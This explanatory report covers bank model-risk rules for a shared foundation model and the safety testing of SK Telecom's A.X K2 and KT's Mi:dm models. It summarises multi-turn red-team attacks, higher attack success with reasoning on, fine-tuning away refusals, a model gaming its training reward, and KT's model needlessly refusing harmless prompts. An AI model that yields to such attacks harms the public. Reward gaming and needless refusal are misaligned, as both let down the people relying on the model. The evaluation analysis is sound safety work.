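The bank first has to decide what to list. The agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Each add-on clearly fits this definition because it estimates something specific, such as the chance of default. The shared model fits less clearly because its embedding does not estimate anything in particular. The bank should still list it, with links to the six add-ons, so that someone looking up the credit score can see that it depends on the same model as the marketing messages.

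Grading models by importance works well for a foundation model with several uses. Under the American guidance, a model's importance depends on its purpose and on how much the bank's decisions rely on it, so credit scoring would rank high and predicting whether messages will be opened would rank low. The shared model should take the grade of its most important use. The agencies also want banks to consider risk across models, including the risk from several models relying on the same data or methods, which is the danger when they are all built on one foundation model.

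Documentation is harder because it begins with a clear statement of purpose, and the shared model's purpose can only be broad, such as summarising customers' behaviour, which nobody can test directly. Reviewers also cannot read through all the inputs. A traditional credit formula might use a few dozen variables, whereas PRAGMA learned from billions of events, some containing free text. Reviewers could check each kind of field and sample the rest. Raman and colleagues propose recording, for each saved version of a model, where its data came from and which uses are permitted. With such a record, the bank could notice that data it held only for fraud checks was about to influence its marketing.

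#### Validation when there is no right answer

Validation has three parts. The first is checking conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design and data suit its purpose. Nobody can fully explain in theory why a model with a billion parameters produces a particular embedding, so the agencies accept other evidence, such as a comparison with different models.

A bank can compare its credit-scoring model with many others. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Two recent pretrained models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, with the largest gains where data was scarce or defaults were rare. But banks and regulators still use logistic regression, a simple formula with a weight for each input, as a reference. If the bank's expensive model barely beat that formula, a validator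 would have good reason to reject the model, because the formula is much easier to explain.

The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Some of the six uses suit it much better than others:

| Use | What the bank can check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | Whether borrowers default within 12 months | The bank never learns whether people it refused would have repaid |
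| Fraud detection | Confirmed fraud | A blocked payment may never get a clear verdict |
| Profitability | Later income from the customer | The bank's own offers affect the result |
| Subscriptions | Payments that staff have labelled | Labelling takes time |
| Product recommendations | Whether the customer buys | A purchase does not show that the product suited the customer |
| Opening a message | Whether the customer opened it | Few |

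A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which is a serious problem. If its model wrongly rejected every seasonal worker, the bank would have no repayment records to reveal the mistake, and its default rate might even look good. The bank could get some evidence by lending to a small random sample of people just below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

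The embedding has no correct value to compare it against. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) discusses the same difficulty at insurers and suggests comparing predictions made with and without the embedding, which would show whether it helps with a particular task. But an embedding can misrepresent its source without containing any statement that a reviewer could check, and good results on six tasks would be little evidence that it was safe to use for a seventh.

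#### Approval and retraining

Approving each use separately deals with part of that problem. If the marketing department wanted to use the same embeddings to choose customers for an overdraft offer, the American guidance would call for more analysis first. Frontier labs release general models for a vast range of uses and cannot review each one. The agencies let a bank use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent, provided the bank considers the model's limitations, tells the people concerned and adds suitable controls.

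The third part of validation is monitoring, which frequent retraining makes much harder. If the bank retrained the shared model every month, each new version could affect all six uses, so validators would have 72 checks to do a year. Defaults take 12 months to measure, so by the time the bank had full results for one version, it would have released a dozen newer ones.

Retraining can also change what the numbers in an embedding mean. Blier-Wong warns that an insurer comparing foundation models can keep its final pricing formula fixed only if the models' outputs have the same meaning and a compatible format. The bank would face the same problem with each new version of its model and might have to refit every add-on.

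One solution is to keep the version used for credit fixed for a year and update the fraud version more often, since fraudsters change their methods quickly. The bank would then have to maintain two shared models and would lose some of the savings. How often to update is still unsettled. Raman and colleagues point out that fast updates can make a model forget relationships that still hold, while slow updates leave outdated ones in place.

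To retire the shared model, the bank would need a replacement for all six uses. It should also keep the old version and its validation results so that it can reconstruct a decision if a customer complains.

Baesens and colleagues suggest that using one type of pretrained model for several credit estimates could simplify validation and monitoring. That is plausible when the estimates are closely related, such as the chance of default and the size of the loss. Raman and colleagues worry more about models that span many areas, because these tie together data access, updates and governance, so they recommend separate specialist models that can share information. Their argument is stronger for a model that serves both lending and marketing, since a harmless improvement for one could require the bank to review the other again.

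### Lawful credit decisions

A lender can break the law even if its credit model is well validated. The EU AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use, and American lenders must not discriminate and must give reasons when they refuse credit. Baesens and colleagues write that the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and recent revisions to the Basel capital accord require financial institutions to demonstrate that their risk models are explainable and free from discriminatory bias against historically disadvantaged groups.

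Model risk management covers these duties poorly. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are mostly problems for the bank, such as losses and errors in its accounts. The guidance does not mention discrimination or the reasons given to customers. A bank could therefore follow it carefully without comparing how often it wrongly refuses people from different groups.

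American examiners also have less written guidance on credit models than before. The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance, in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new text. The withdrawal did not change the lending laws. Morrison Foerster explains that, under the November framework, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, although AI's complexity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice a violation.

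Baesens and colleagues cite evidence that credit-scoring models can be biased and that machine learning is especially vulnerable to this, and they point to a statistical test lenders can use to check for bias. In the six-use example, the bank would need to test each add-on as well as the shared model, because the same embedding could produce fair results for two groups in fraud detection but unfair ones in lending.

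Giving reasons is even harder. Banks often use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the model's inputs. With a traditional model, SHAP might attribute most of a refusal to two missed payments, but with an embedding it might attribute it to the embedding's 17th number, which is useless as a reason. The bank would have to trace the result back to events in the account. SHAP also explains wrong predictions, so a convincing explanation would not prove that the refusal was justified.

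### Supervisors' access and the labs' openness

Bank examiners have authority that outside testers of frontier labs mostly lack. METR needed Anthropic's agreement to test Claude Opus 5.5, whereas a bank cannot refuse supervision. US examiners have begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, now have a published set of questions, documents and risk tiers for this purpose, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Six people familiar with the matter told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

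At the same time, *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, is limiting the number of days its examiners can spend at a bank. This reduces how much they can see. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies have also set new standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation.

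There is a reasonable case for that change, because a bank can document a bad model well. But much of model risk management consists of process and documentation, which can reveal a problem before it causes a loss. An examiner who learns that nobody independent has checked a new credit model may now find it harder to object if the loans are still performing well. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop the limits on criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

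Frontier labs do better at publishing results and testing for deliberate misuse. SR 26-2 mentions misuse, but mainly in the sense of using a sound model for the wrong purpose, and it does not mention red-teaming. Other supervisors' documents come closer to addressing deliberate misuse. MAS's 2025 draft listed prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model relies on. The OCC's November framework has a section on cybersecurity and suggests treating an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. Neither goes as far as the labs' tests of whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon. Few banks need such tests unless, like Sberbank, they release a general-purpose model.

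Usually, only a bank and its supervisor can see the bank's model validation files. Someone refused a loan cannot check whether the validator found that the model performed badly for people with short credit histories, and researchers cannot compare banks. Secrecy is useful because publishing a fraud model's weaknesses would help fraudsters, and a bank may be more candid in a private file. The supervisor can read the file on the public's behalf, but this only helps if the supervisor inspects it carefully. The public cannot easily tell how thoroughly an examiner reviewed it, if at all.

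Singapore is partly open about how financial institutions manage AI risk. In March 2026 MAS published an AI risk management toolkit with case studies from participating financial institutions, and a few days later the country's banking association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI, according to Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. Supervisors elsewhere could similarly publish anonymised findings from their examinations, including how often validators had delayed a model or sent it back.

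## SK Telecom: a 688-billion-parameter model released to everyone

In 2026, SK Telecom published the weights of two large language models, the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in January and the larger A.X K2 in August. K2's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. Like GigaChat 4, K2 is too large for most home users, since it needs at least 800 gigabytes of graphics memory. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, recorded 6,757 downloads in one month.

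SK Telecom has also published how often attackers got harmful answers out of K2, a figure missing from Sberbank's documents on its earlier GigaChat models. K2 resists these attacks well when it answers immediately, but much less well when it reasons first.

### How SK Telecom trained K2 to handle harmful requests

SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists maths, code and tool use among its categories of fine-tuning data, but not safety, and it reports no safety tests. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and earns rewards for good ones, only to make K1 better at following instructions. K1's training did include safety examples, however, according to the later *A.X K2 Technical Report*.

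*ESSA* (Park, Jung and Cheon, 2026) describes the method behind those examples. The method is meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests and from complying with attackers who build up to a harmful request over several messages. It starts with a short constitution that sets priorities. Language models then draft safety rules for particular situations, judge the drafts from several perspectives, remove repetition and revise them over many rounds.

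For K2, SK Telecom used 50 sets of rules, one for each combination of five subject areas and ten kinds of task. It collected prompts in English and Korean, including harmful requests and harmless ones that models tend to refuse. A "teacher" model received each prompt with the matching rules, reasoned about it and wrote an answer. The answer could not cite the rules and had to explain any limits in ordinary language. Filters then removed answers with dangerous details, private information or needless refusals.

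SK Telecom prefers an answer that helps with the harmless part of a request. If someone asks for a threatening letter to a debtor, for example, a good answer might be a firm but lawful reminder.

In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge model scored K2's answers to attack prompts on nine dimensions, including insults, adult content, illegal activity, hate and bias. The nine also included whether the answer was informative and whether K2 had understood the request. SK Telecom added safety training only in the later stages and always combined it with training in other skills, because training one skill alone had led the model to exploit the scoring and get worse at others.

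SK Telecom used about 100,000 prompts across all of K2's reinforcement learning but does not disclose how many concerned safety. It also publishes no over-refusal rate for K2, so outsiders can see whether the model became harder to attack but not whether it stopped refusing harmless requests, which was one of the method's two aims.

### The red-team results

SK Telecom's staff wrote 224 attack prompts in Korean and collected them at an internal red-teaming event. About 78 per cent are conversations that build towards a harmful request. The typical conversation has six messages and the longest has 78. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged every answer against fixed criteria and labelled each attack a success or a failure.

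The team tested K2, K1 and two Chinese open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and GLM-5.1. Each model answered the prompts once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on. The table gives the attack success rates, the number of successful attacks and the uncertainty from using only 224 prompts.

| Model | Reasoning off | 95% range | Reasoning on | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 12.1% (27) | 8–16% | 33.9% (76) | 28–40% |
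| A.X K1 | 59.4% (133) | 53–66% | 65.2% (146) | 59–71% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.9% (49) | 16–27% | 21.0% (47) | 16–26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 66.1% (148) | 60–72% | 40.6% (91) | 34–47% |

With reasoning off, K2 resisted attacks better than any other model tested, and far better than K1. A third of the attacks on K2 worked when reasoning was on, and Qwen3.5 did clearly better. At least 49 attacks failed when K2 answered immediately but succeeded when it reasoned first.

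The change was largest for malicious use, one of the test's five categories of harm. Of the 57 attacks in that category, 9 succeeded with reasoning off and 30 with it on. Against Qwen3.5 with reasoning on, 14 of the same 57 succeeded.

In K2's model card, SK Telecom recommends the reasoning mode when accuracy matters more than speed. The company warns in general terms that attackers may still get harmful content from the model, but it leaves the red-team rates out of the card. A developer who follows this advice when building a legal assistant, for example, will choose the more vulnerable mode and will have to read the technical report to learn how vulnerable it is.

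SK Telecom concludes that longer reasoning can make a model easier to attack and says it is still working on the problem. Reasoning can't be harmful in itself, since it left Qwen3.5's rate almost unchanged and cut GLM-5.1's by 25.5 points. SK Telecom suggests the effect depends on how a model's safe behaviour is divided between its reasoning and its final answer.

K2's training data may also have contributed. Safety examples made up about 2% of the fine-tuning examples without reasoning, but only about 0.5% of those with it, so K2 was trained on relatively few examples of reasoning through a harmful request. Later reinforcement learning used both modes about equally, but this evidently did not close the gap. SK Telecom could test this explanation by adding more safety examples with reasoning and repeating the red-team test.

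### What 224 prompts can show

An attack success rate is an estimate, because a different set of prompts would have given a somewhat different result. If a share *p* of *n* independent prompts succeeds, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For K2 with reasoning off, 27 of 224 prompts succeeded, so *p* is 0.12 and the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. Roughly two standard errors either way gives a range of 8 to 16 per cent.

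Halving the range would take four times as many prompts, and an estimate accurate to within one point would take about 4,000.

The test is large enough to show that K2 improved on K1, because the gap with reasoning off is 47 points. K2's lead over Qwen3.5 in that mode is probably real too. It measured about 10 points, but anything from 3 to 17 would fit the data. SK Telecom describes K2 as "well ahead" of GLM-5.1 with reasoning on, which is too strong, because the gap is only 15 prompts and chance could explain it.

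All the models faced the same attacks, so SK Telecom could make these comparisons more precise, without writing new prompts, by publishing which attacks succeeded against each model. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) recommends this kind of paired comparison whenever a developer updates a model, because a better overall score can hide failures that an earlier version avoided. The published totals don't show whether some attacks that failed against K1 now work against K2.

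The results for single categories are much less certain. In the information and safety violations category, 3 of 28 attacks worked with reasoning off, and the true rate could be from about 4 to 27 per cent. All the ranges may be too narrow, because they are calculated as if the prompts were independent. If one employee wrote ten versions of the same trick, those ten prompts would provide little more information than one.

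Sampling error is also only part of the uncertainty. Several choices in the test could have shifted the results in one direction, and a larger set of similar prompts would not correct for them:

- SK Telecom does not disclose which model its staff attacked when they wrote the prompts. If they kept prompts that had worked on K1, K1's rate would be too high and K2's improvement would look too large. GLM-5.1's similar rate with reasoning off suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation.
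- The training also used red-team prompts. SK Telecom does not mention whether it kept them separate from the test prompts, so K2 may have practised on similar attacks while the Chinese models had not.
- SK Telecom reports no human check of GPT-5's labels. If GPT-5 misjudged one answer in 20, about 11 labels would be wrong, which is a lot beside K2's 27 successful attacks. The company also does not name the judge it used in training. If that was GPT-5 too, K2 may partly have learned what GPT-5 accepts.

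Real attackers can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 72 per cent of the time. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but a persistent attacker should still succeed more often than the published rate.

The test is therefore most useful to SK Telecom, for comparing versions and finding weak spots such as the reasoning mode. It is a poor guide to how often K2 would give harmful answers to the public, most of whom never attack it, or how well K2 would withstand a skilled outside attacker.

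### The contest that funded both models

SK Telecom built both models for South Korea's Independent AI Foundation Model project, a contest in which the Ministry of Science and ICT supports several teams and eliminates some after each round. Each second-round winner will get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which cost around 40 billion won to rent, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*.

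In the first round, K1 scored 9.2 out of 10 on a benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), tying for first place with LG AI Research's model, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. The benchmark covered maths, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety, and the state's AI Safety Institute helped assess the last two, according to Digital Today. Seven months later, SK Telecom published its own test, in which most attacks on K1 succeeded.

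Both results can be right, because the NIA score combines safety with other abilities, and strong maths could make up for weak safety. If the five areas counted equally, K1 could have reached 9.2 with only 60 per cent on safety and full marks in the other four. It is unlikely to have had full marks in all four, so its safety score was probably higher.

A bigger reason is probably that the two tests measured different things. A model can refuse a direct request for a bomb recipe and still provide one after six messages of role play. SK Telecom's test consists entirely of attacks, most of them conversations. Kim (2026), in *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points*, calls the NIA evaluation confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many of its safety questions were attacks, if any. They therefore cannot treat the 9.2 as evidence that K1 would resist a determined user.

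Safety counted for little in either round:

| | Round one, January 2026 | Round two, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIA benchmark, including safety | 10 points | 15 points |
| Other benchmarks | 30 points | 25 points |
| Expert evaluation | 35 points | 35 points |
| User evaluation | 25 points | 25 points |
| SK Telecom's NIA score | 9.2 | 13.4 |
| Points for safety if all NIA areas counted equally | 2 | 3.75 |

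The last row is only a rough guide. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) lists eight areas for the second NIA benchmark, including "safety" and "social safety". *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (Money Today, 2026) lists seven, with safety as a single area. The areas probably also had different weights, since the rival company Upstage had the highest raw total but SK Telecom had the highest final score. Whatever the weights, the benchmark's safety questions could not have been worth more than 10 points in the first round or 15 in the second.

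Their actual influence on the second round was smaller still, because the best and worst NIA scores were only 0.7 points apart, compared with 4.1 points on an international index of general ability. SK Telecom came first overall with 70.6 points, and Motif Technologies was eliminated with 65.8, 3.2 points behind third place. Motif would still have lost if it had matched the best NIA score. In the last month before the evaluation, a team had much more to gain from working on coding or usability than on safety.

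Expert judges could also reward safety, and Money Today reports that LG AI Research received credit for its attention to trustworthy AI. But the ministry gave independence higher priority by making it a minimum standard. Teams had to train their models from scratch, and the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud for missing that standard even though its benchmark scores were good enough. The published accounts of the scoring mention no such minimum for safety. The ministry could easily have added one, for instance by having the AI Safety Institute attack each model and requiring teams to fix serious failures before they published the weights.

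The NIA benchmark is the only outside safety test of K2 with a published score, and that score combines safety with other measures. In its documents on K2, SK Telecom does not mention any other outside safety tester or report results from the red-team event that the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, held in March 2026.

### What the model card tells developers

SK Telecom writes in K2's model card that the model can reproduce stereotypes about gender, age, region, occupation and nationality, and that the company did not run a dedicated quantitative test for bias. Bias was one of the nine dimensions the judge scored during training, but rewarding fairer answers does not show how biased the finished model is. SK Telecom tells developers to test K2 for their own users and tasks. A large bank could do that, but a small company may not have the staff.

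The card also warns that the reported benchmarks are mostly single-turn, meaning they test the model's answer to one message, while most uses of a chatbot involve several. The main exception among the benchmarks is the red-team test, which would be more useful on the card than in a long technical report.

SK Telecom writes that K2 should not be the sole or main basis for medical, legal or employment decisions, or for deciding who qualifies for credit. It also asks developers to keep a person involved in important decisions and to add their own safeguards, but the licence does not require them to follow any of this advice.

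Another of the company's tests supports the warning about high-stakes uses. The company asked K2 and five other models 836 questions about Korean manufacturing, including 166 that had no valid answer and that the models were supposed to identify as unanswerable. K2 scored highest, with 69.0 out of 100, mainly because it was better at recognising the unanswerable questions. Its score barely fell, to 67.8, when a user insisted on a wrong answer, but dropped to 41.4 when a supplied document contained a false claim.

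That score was still the highest of the six models, but it would be a serious weakness in a product that answers from company documents. One outdated manual could mislead K2 much more than a stubborn user could. SK Telecom calls closing this gap a priority.

The card lists an address for reports of harmful outputs, suspected misuse, vulnerabilities and copyright claims, which people can use even if they have been harmed by K2 without ever using it. This channel is more specific than the general support page given in one of Anthropic's system cards, but SK Telecom does not explain who reads the reports or how quickly they respond.

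SK Telecom does not describe a release review for either model. The K2 report credits three people for "Business & Compliance", but does not mention whether they could have delayed the release. Han and colleagues propose a simple procedure that would suit a company like SK Telecom. The developer compares the old and new versions on a fixed set of safety prompts, then releases the new version, blocks it or refers it to someone for a decision. K2 would probably have passed a comparison with K1 on SK Telecom's prompts. If the company had set a limit in advance on the success rate in each mode, it might have held the reasoning mode back for more training.

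The improvement also came too late for people who already have copies of K1. SK Telecom could add a warning with the new attack results to K1's page, so that at least new users choose K2.

### Whether a model behind the frontier needs dangerous-capability tests

SK Telecom does not mention any dangerous-capability evaluation in its documents on K2. The red-team test's malicious-use category measures only whether K2 agrees to a harmful request, not how useful its help would be. South Korea's AI Basic Act sets separate legal duties, some of which depend on training compute, but a dangerous-capability evaluation could be worthwhile even if the law did not require one.

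There is a good argument that K2 does not need one. It scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and work as an agent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). The leading models scored between 61 and 63 at the time. Better open models were also available. China's Kimi-K2.6 completed 65.9 per cent of the command-line tasks in Terminal Bench 2.1, compared with 36.0 per cent for K2. As with GigaChat 4, withholding K2 would therefore do little to stop hackers. Testing also takes time and specialist staff, which SK Telecom might put to better use fixing the reasoning mode.

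The argument is convincing for hacking but weaker for biology and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, K2 scored 85.6 per cent and Kimi 91.1 per cent, a much smaller gap than on command-line work. Neither test measures whether a model can help someone make a weapon. An overall index can also hide strengths in particular areas. K2 solved 45.8 per cent of the problems in Apex, a set of very hard maths questions, while the next-best open model in the comparison solved 28.1 per cent. SK Telecom would need to check directly whether K2 has a similar lead in any dangerous capability.

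The published scores may also understate what K2 could do if others trained it further. SK Telecom attributes K2's weak results as an agent partly to limited reinforcement learning and sees clear room for improvement. Anyone with the weights and enough chips could do that extra training, and could also train K2 to stop refusing. Even without changes, more than half of the malicious-use attacks succeeded when K2 reasoned first. Its refusals therefore offer little protection, and safety depends heavily on what K2 can do.

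Another problem with comparisons to other open models is that every developer can make them. After SK Telecom points to Kimi, the next developer can point to SK Telecom's K2. The comparison is reassuring only if someone has tested the stronger model and published the result. If nobody has, a danger could emerge after release, when SK Telecom can no longer recall K2.

Researchers have not settled which models need this kind of scrutiny. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July meeting, mentions a proposal for what should trigger a safety review. It also mentions work on building in safeguards by filtering the pretraining data. These safeguards are meant to be hard to remove, which would make them particularly suitable for open-weight models.

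SK Telecom could use such filters too. K2's existing filters favour educational and difficult text, so they would probably keep a detailed paper on making a virus more infectious. The company does not mention removing such material.

A short test before release would be a sensible compromise. SK Telecom could train a copy of K2 not to refuse requests, give that copy and a stronger open model the same biology, chemistry and hacking tasks, and publish the comparison. If K2 offered no more help than the other model, the company would have evidence for releasing it. If K2 did better on a dangerous task, outside experts could investigate before the weights became public. The test would cost little compared with pretraining K2.

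The case for testing will get stronger if the contest succeeds. The ministry wants the models to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, which would have required a score above 57 in August, according to Money Today. SK Telecom plans to scale up towards a trillion parameters, and the third round will cut the three remaining teams to two. If the company waits until its models have caught up, it will be developing its first dangerous-capability tests when a bad result could eliminate it from the contest.

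## KT: a telecom with its own safety department and published tests

KT, SK Telecom's rival, set up a Responsible AI Center and appointed a Chief Responsible AI Officer in 2024. It was the first South Korean telecom to do so, according to Digital Today. The center published its methods and results in KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* in September 2025 and revised the report in March 2026.

Most of the published results concern Mi:dm 2.0 Base, an 11.5-billion-parameter language model. KT built it by training an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch and then adding layers. KT's *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports training compute of 1.74 × 10²³ operations, somewhat less than BloombergGPT's. Anyone can download the model and use it commercially. *Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro* (2026) describes a newer KT model with 32 billion parameters.

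KT's safety training for Mi:dm 2.0 began with standard templates for refusing, giving a reason and referring the user to an expert. The company then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Models that had this second stage scored 24 percentage points higher on safety than models without it.

### How KT grades an answer

KT sorts risks into eleven categories in three groups:

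- Content safety: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness.
- Socio-economic risks: political and religious neutrality, anthropomorphism (an AI claiming to have feelings or rights), and sensitive uses, such as specialist advice that could sway an important decision.
- Legal and rights-related risks: privacy, illegal or unethical acts, copyright, and weaponization.

Each answer gets a severity grade from 0 to 3. Only grade 0 counts as safe, so even a mildly harmful answer fails.

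KT trains its human raters, and several of them grade each answer independently. The company then calculates Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

KT has the answers graded again if kappa falls below 0.75. This threshold is demanding when most answers are safe. If two raters each call 90 per cent of answers safe, they would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance, and would need to agree about 95.5 per cent of the time to reach 0.75. Finally, two language models grade the same answers, and KT's specialists compare the models' grades with the human ones and review the result. KT does not report how many raters took part or what kappa they reached.

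### Harmful requests and harmless ones

KT ran the same tests on Mi:dm 2.0 Base, two versions of LG AI Research's EXAONE 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1:

| Model | Safe answers to harmful prompts | Proper answers to harmless prompts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi:dm 2.0 Base (11.5B) | 92.4% | 86.9% | 36.7% |
| EXAONE 3.5 (32B) | 88.6% | 100% | 40.2% |
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8B) | 81.5% | 100% | 49.2% |
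| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 73.5% | 100% | 41.8% |

Mi:dm handled harmful prompts best and was the only model that refused harmless ones. Most of the needless refusals were in content safety, where the model answered 78.7 per cent of harmless prompts properly. KT calls this a natural trade-off for the model's high safety score in the same area.

Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends on who uses the model. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests on sensitive topics and 100 of them are harmful. At the published rates, Mi:dm would give about 8 harmful answers and the larger EXAONE about 11, but Mi:dm would also refuse about 118 legitimate requests and EXAONE none. That trade-off could be reasonable if the harmful answers concerned suicide methods, but it would be a poor one if they were mildly partisan remarks about politics. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because KT built the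 harmless test prompts around its risk categories.

KT does not give the size of either test, but the percentages it has published for both models fit a set of 2,200 harmful prompts, or 200 per category, and only 69 harmless ones. If those sizes are right, Mi:dm 2.0 refused 9 of the 69 harmless prompts, and its true rate of proper answers could be anywhere from about 77 to 93 per cent. The perfect scores are also uncertain, because a model that needlessly refused one harmless request in 50 would still have about a one-in-four chance of answering all 69 properly. KT has therefore tested for harmlessness much more carefully than for over-refusal, although it acknowledges that a useful model must be harmless and also avoid needless refusals.

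The newer model's results suggest that the trade-off is partly avoidable. Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro gave safe answers to 96.1 per cent of harmful prompts without reasoning and 96.3 per cent with it. It properly answered 98.6 per cent of harmless prompts without reasoning, which fits one refusal out of 69, and all of them with reasoning. One plausible cause is that KT now wants the model to refuse, deflect or give a restricted answer depending on the user's apparent intent and the topic. The larger model may also be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

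Naver's HyperCLOVA X, which KT also tested, still had a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Without reasoning, it had the highest safety score of the four models, 97.6 per cent, but answered only 76.8 per cent of harmless prompts properly.

### Thirty thousand attacks

For red-teaming, KT wrote basic harmful requests in all of its eleven categories except anthropomorphism, then disguised them in various ways. This produced about 30,000 adversarial prompts, 95 per cent of them in Korean. About 5,000 are conversations and the rest are single messages. By comparison, SK Telecom's test of A.X K2 had 224 prompts.

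Mi:dm 2.0's lead of 3.5 points over the larger EXAONE is probably not due to chance. With so many prompts, sampling error would be only about half a percentage point if the prompts were independent, though many share the same underlying request. KT still oversells the result by calling the model's performance "exceptional", since more than a third of the attacks, about 11,000, succeeded. Mi:dm's worst category was socio-economic risks, where 46.9 per cent of attacks succeeded and Llama did slightly better.

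A language model scores each answer from 0 to 7. Scores of 1 to 3 mean a harmful answer and count as a successful attack, 4 means a neutral answer, and 5 to 7 mean a refusal. An answer unrelated to the question gets 0 and counts as a failed attack, so a model that misunderstood a complicated prompt and produced nonsense would look safe.

This happens in practice. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models built for particular countries. Seven had attack success rates below 35 per cent, and four of those seven gave irrelevant or incoherent answers more often than proper refusals. KT does not publish how often Mi:dm scored 0. The share may well be small, because the model is strong in Korean, but KT already has the scores and could easily publish them.

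With reasoning on, Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro failed to resist 36.3 per cent of attacks, barely better than the older model's 36.7 per cent. KT may have changed the prompts between the two tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable. If the tests are similar, KT made its model much better at handling plainly harmful requests but hardly improved its resistance to disguised ones. The newer model still did better than the three others KT tested, against which 39.2 to 54.0 per cent of attacks succeeded.

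KT left the results with reasoning switched off blank for all four models. SK Telecom's results showed how much this setting can matter, so a customer who plans to switch reasoning off cannot rely on the 36.3 per cent figure.

### One benchmark, two scores

KT also used a public Korean test, the LLM Trustworthiness Benchmark, which covers bias, hate, illegal acts and sensitive topics. Each item gives the model a potentially harmful question and five answers to choose from. Two answers support the prejudice, and a third declines to support it or stays neutral. Only the remaining two, which are evasive or express an opposing view, count as correct.

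Mi:dm 2.0 scored 83.6 per cent under these rules. This is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on each subcategory, which gives more weight to low scores. For example, scores of 60 and 100 have an ordinary average of 80 but a harmonic mean of 75.

KT objects that a neutral answer is not a biased one. When KT also counted neutral answers as acceptable, Mi:dm's score rose from 83.6 per cent to 97.6 per cent "not unsafe". The first score measures how often Mi:dm chose an answer the benchmark's designers wanted, and the second measures how often it avoided endorsing a prejudice. Most of the difference comes from neutral answers, which would make up roughly 14 per cent of the total.

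KT's objection is reasonable, because a company that mainly wants to know whether its chatbot will repeat a slur should care more about the 2.4 per cent of biased choices than about the neutral ones. But KT published the new score only for its own model. The larger EXAONE scored 87.5 per cent under the original rules and might also have gained from the change, so KT cannot use the 97.6 per cent to support its claim that Mi:dm has judgement specially suited to Korea. KT's case would be stronger if it had chosen the scoring rule before seeing the results or applied it to all four models.

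KT returned to the original scoring for every model when it tested Mi:dm K 2.5 Pro. The new model scored 88.3 per cent with reasoning and 82.4 per cent without, slightly below its predecessor. It improved more clearly on KoBBQ, a test of social bias in Korean settings, from 81.4 per cent to between 92.6 and 94.0 per cent.

### Three tools and one public filter

KT has built three tools for its developers based on its risk categories. The data-cleaning tool masks personal details in training data and deletes sentences that contain abuse, sexual expressions or politically sensitive language. Deleting political language could also remove legitimate debate, and KT does not report how much text it loses this way.

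The evaluation tool lets developers run the safety tests themselves through a web page, with language models as judges. It can also check whether two versions of a model differ by more than chance, so a team could find out before release if an update has made its model less safe.

The third tool, SafetyGuard, filters a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. It has three parts:

- Prompt Guard blocks attempts to manipulate the model before they reach it.
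- The binary content guard labels the model's answer safe or unsafe.
- The multi-label content guard grades the answer from 0 to 3 in each content-safety category, so a service for children can set stricter limits than one for adults.

KT has released only the binary content guard. The company built it by subtracting the parameters of Llama 3.1 from those of Llama Guard 3, a safety filter that Meta made by further training Llama 3.1. The difference roughly represents what the model learned about safety. KT then added this difference to a Korean model derived from Llama and trained the result on Korean examples.

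It also trained the filter on partial answers, cut off at every 100 characters, so the filter can stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it.

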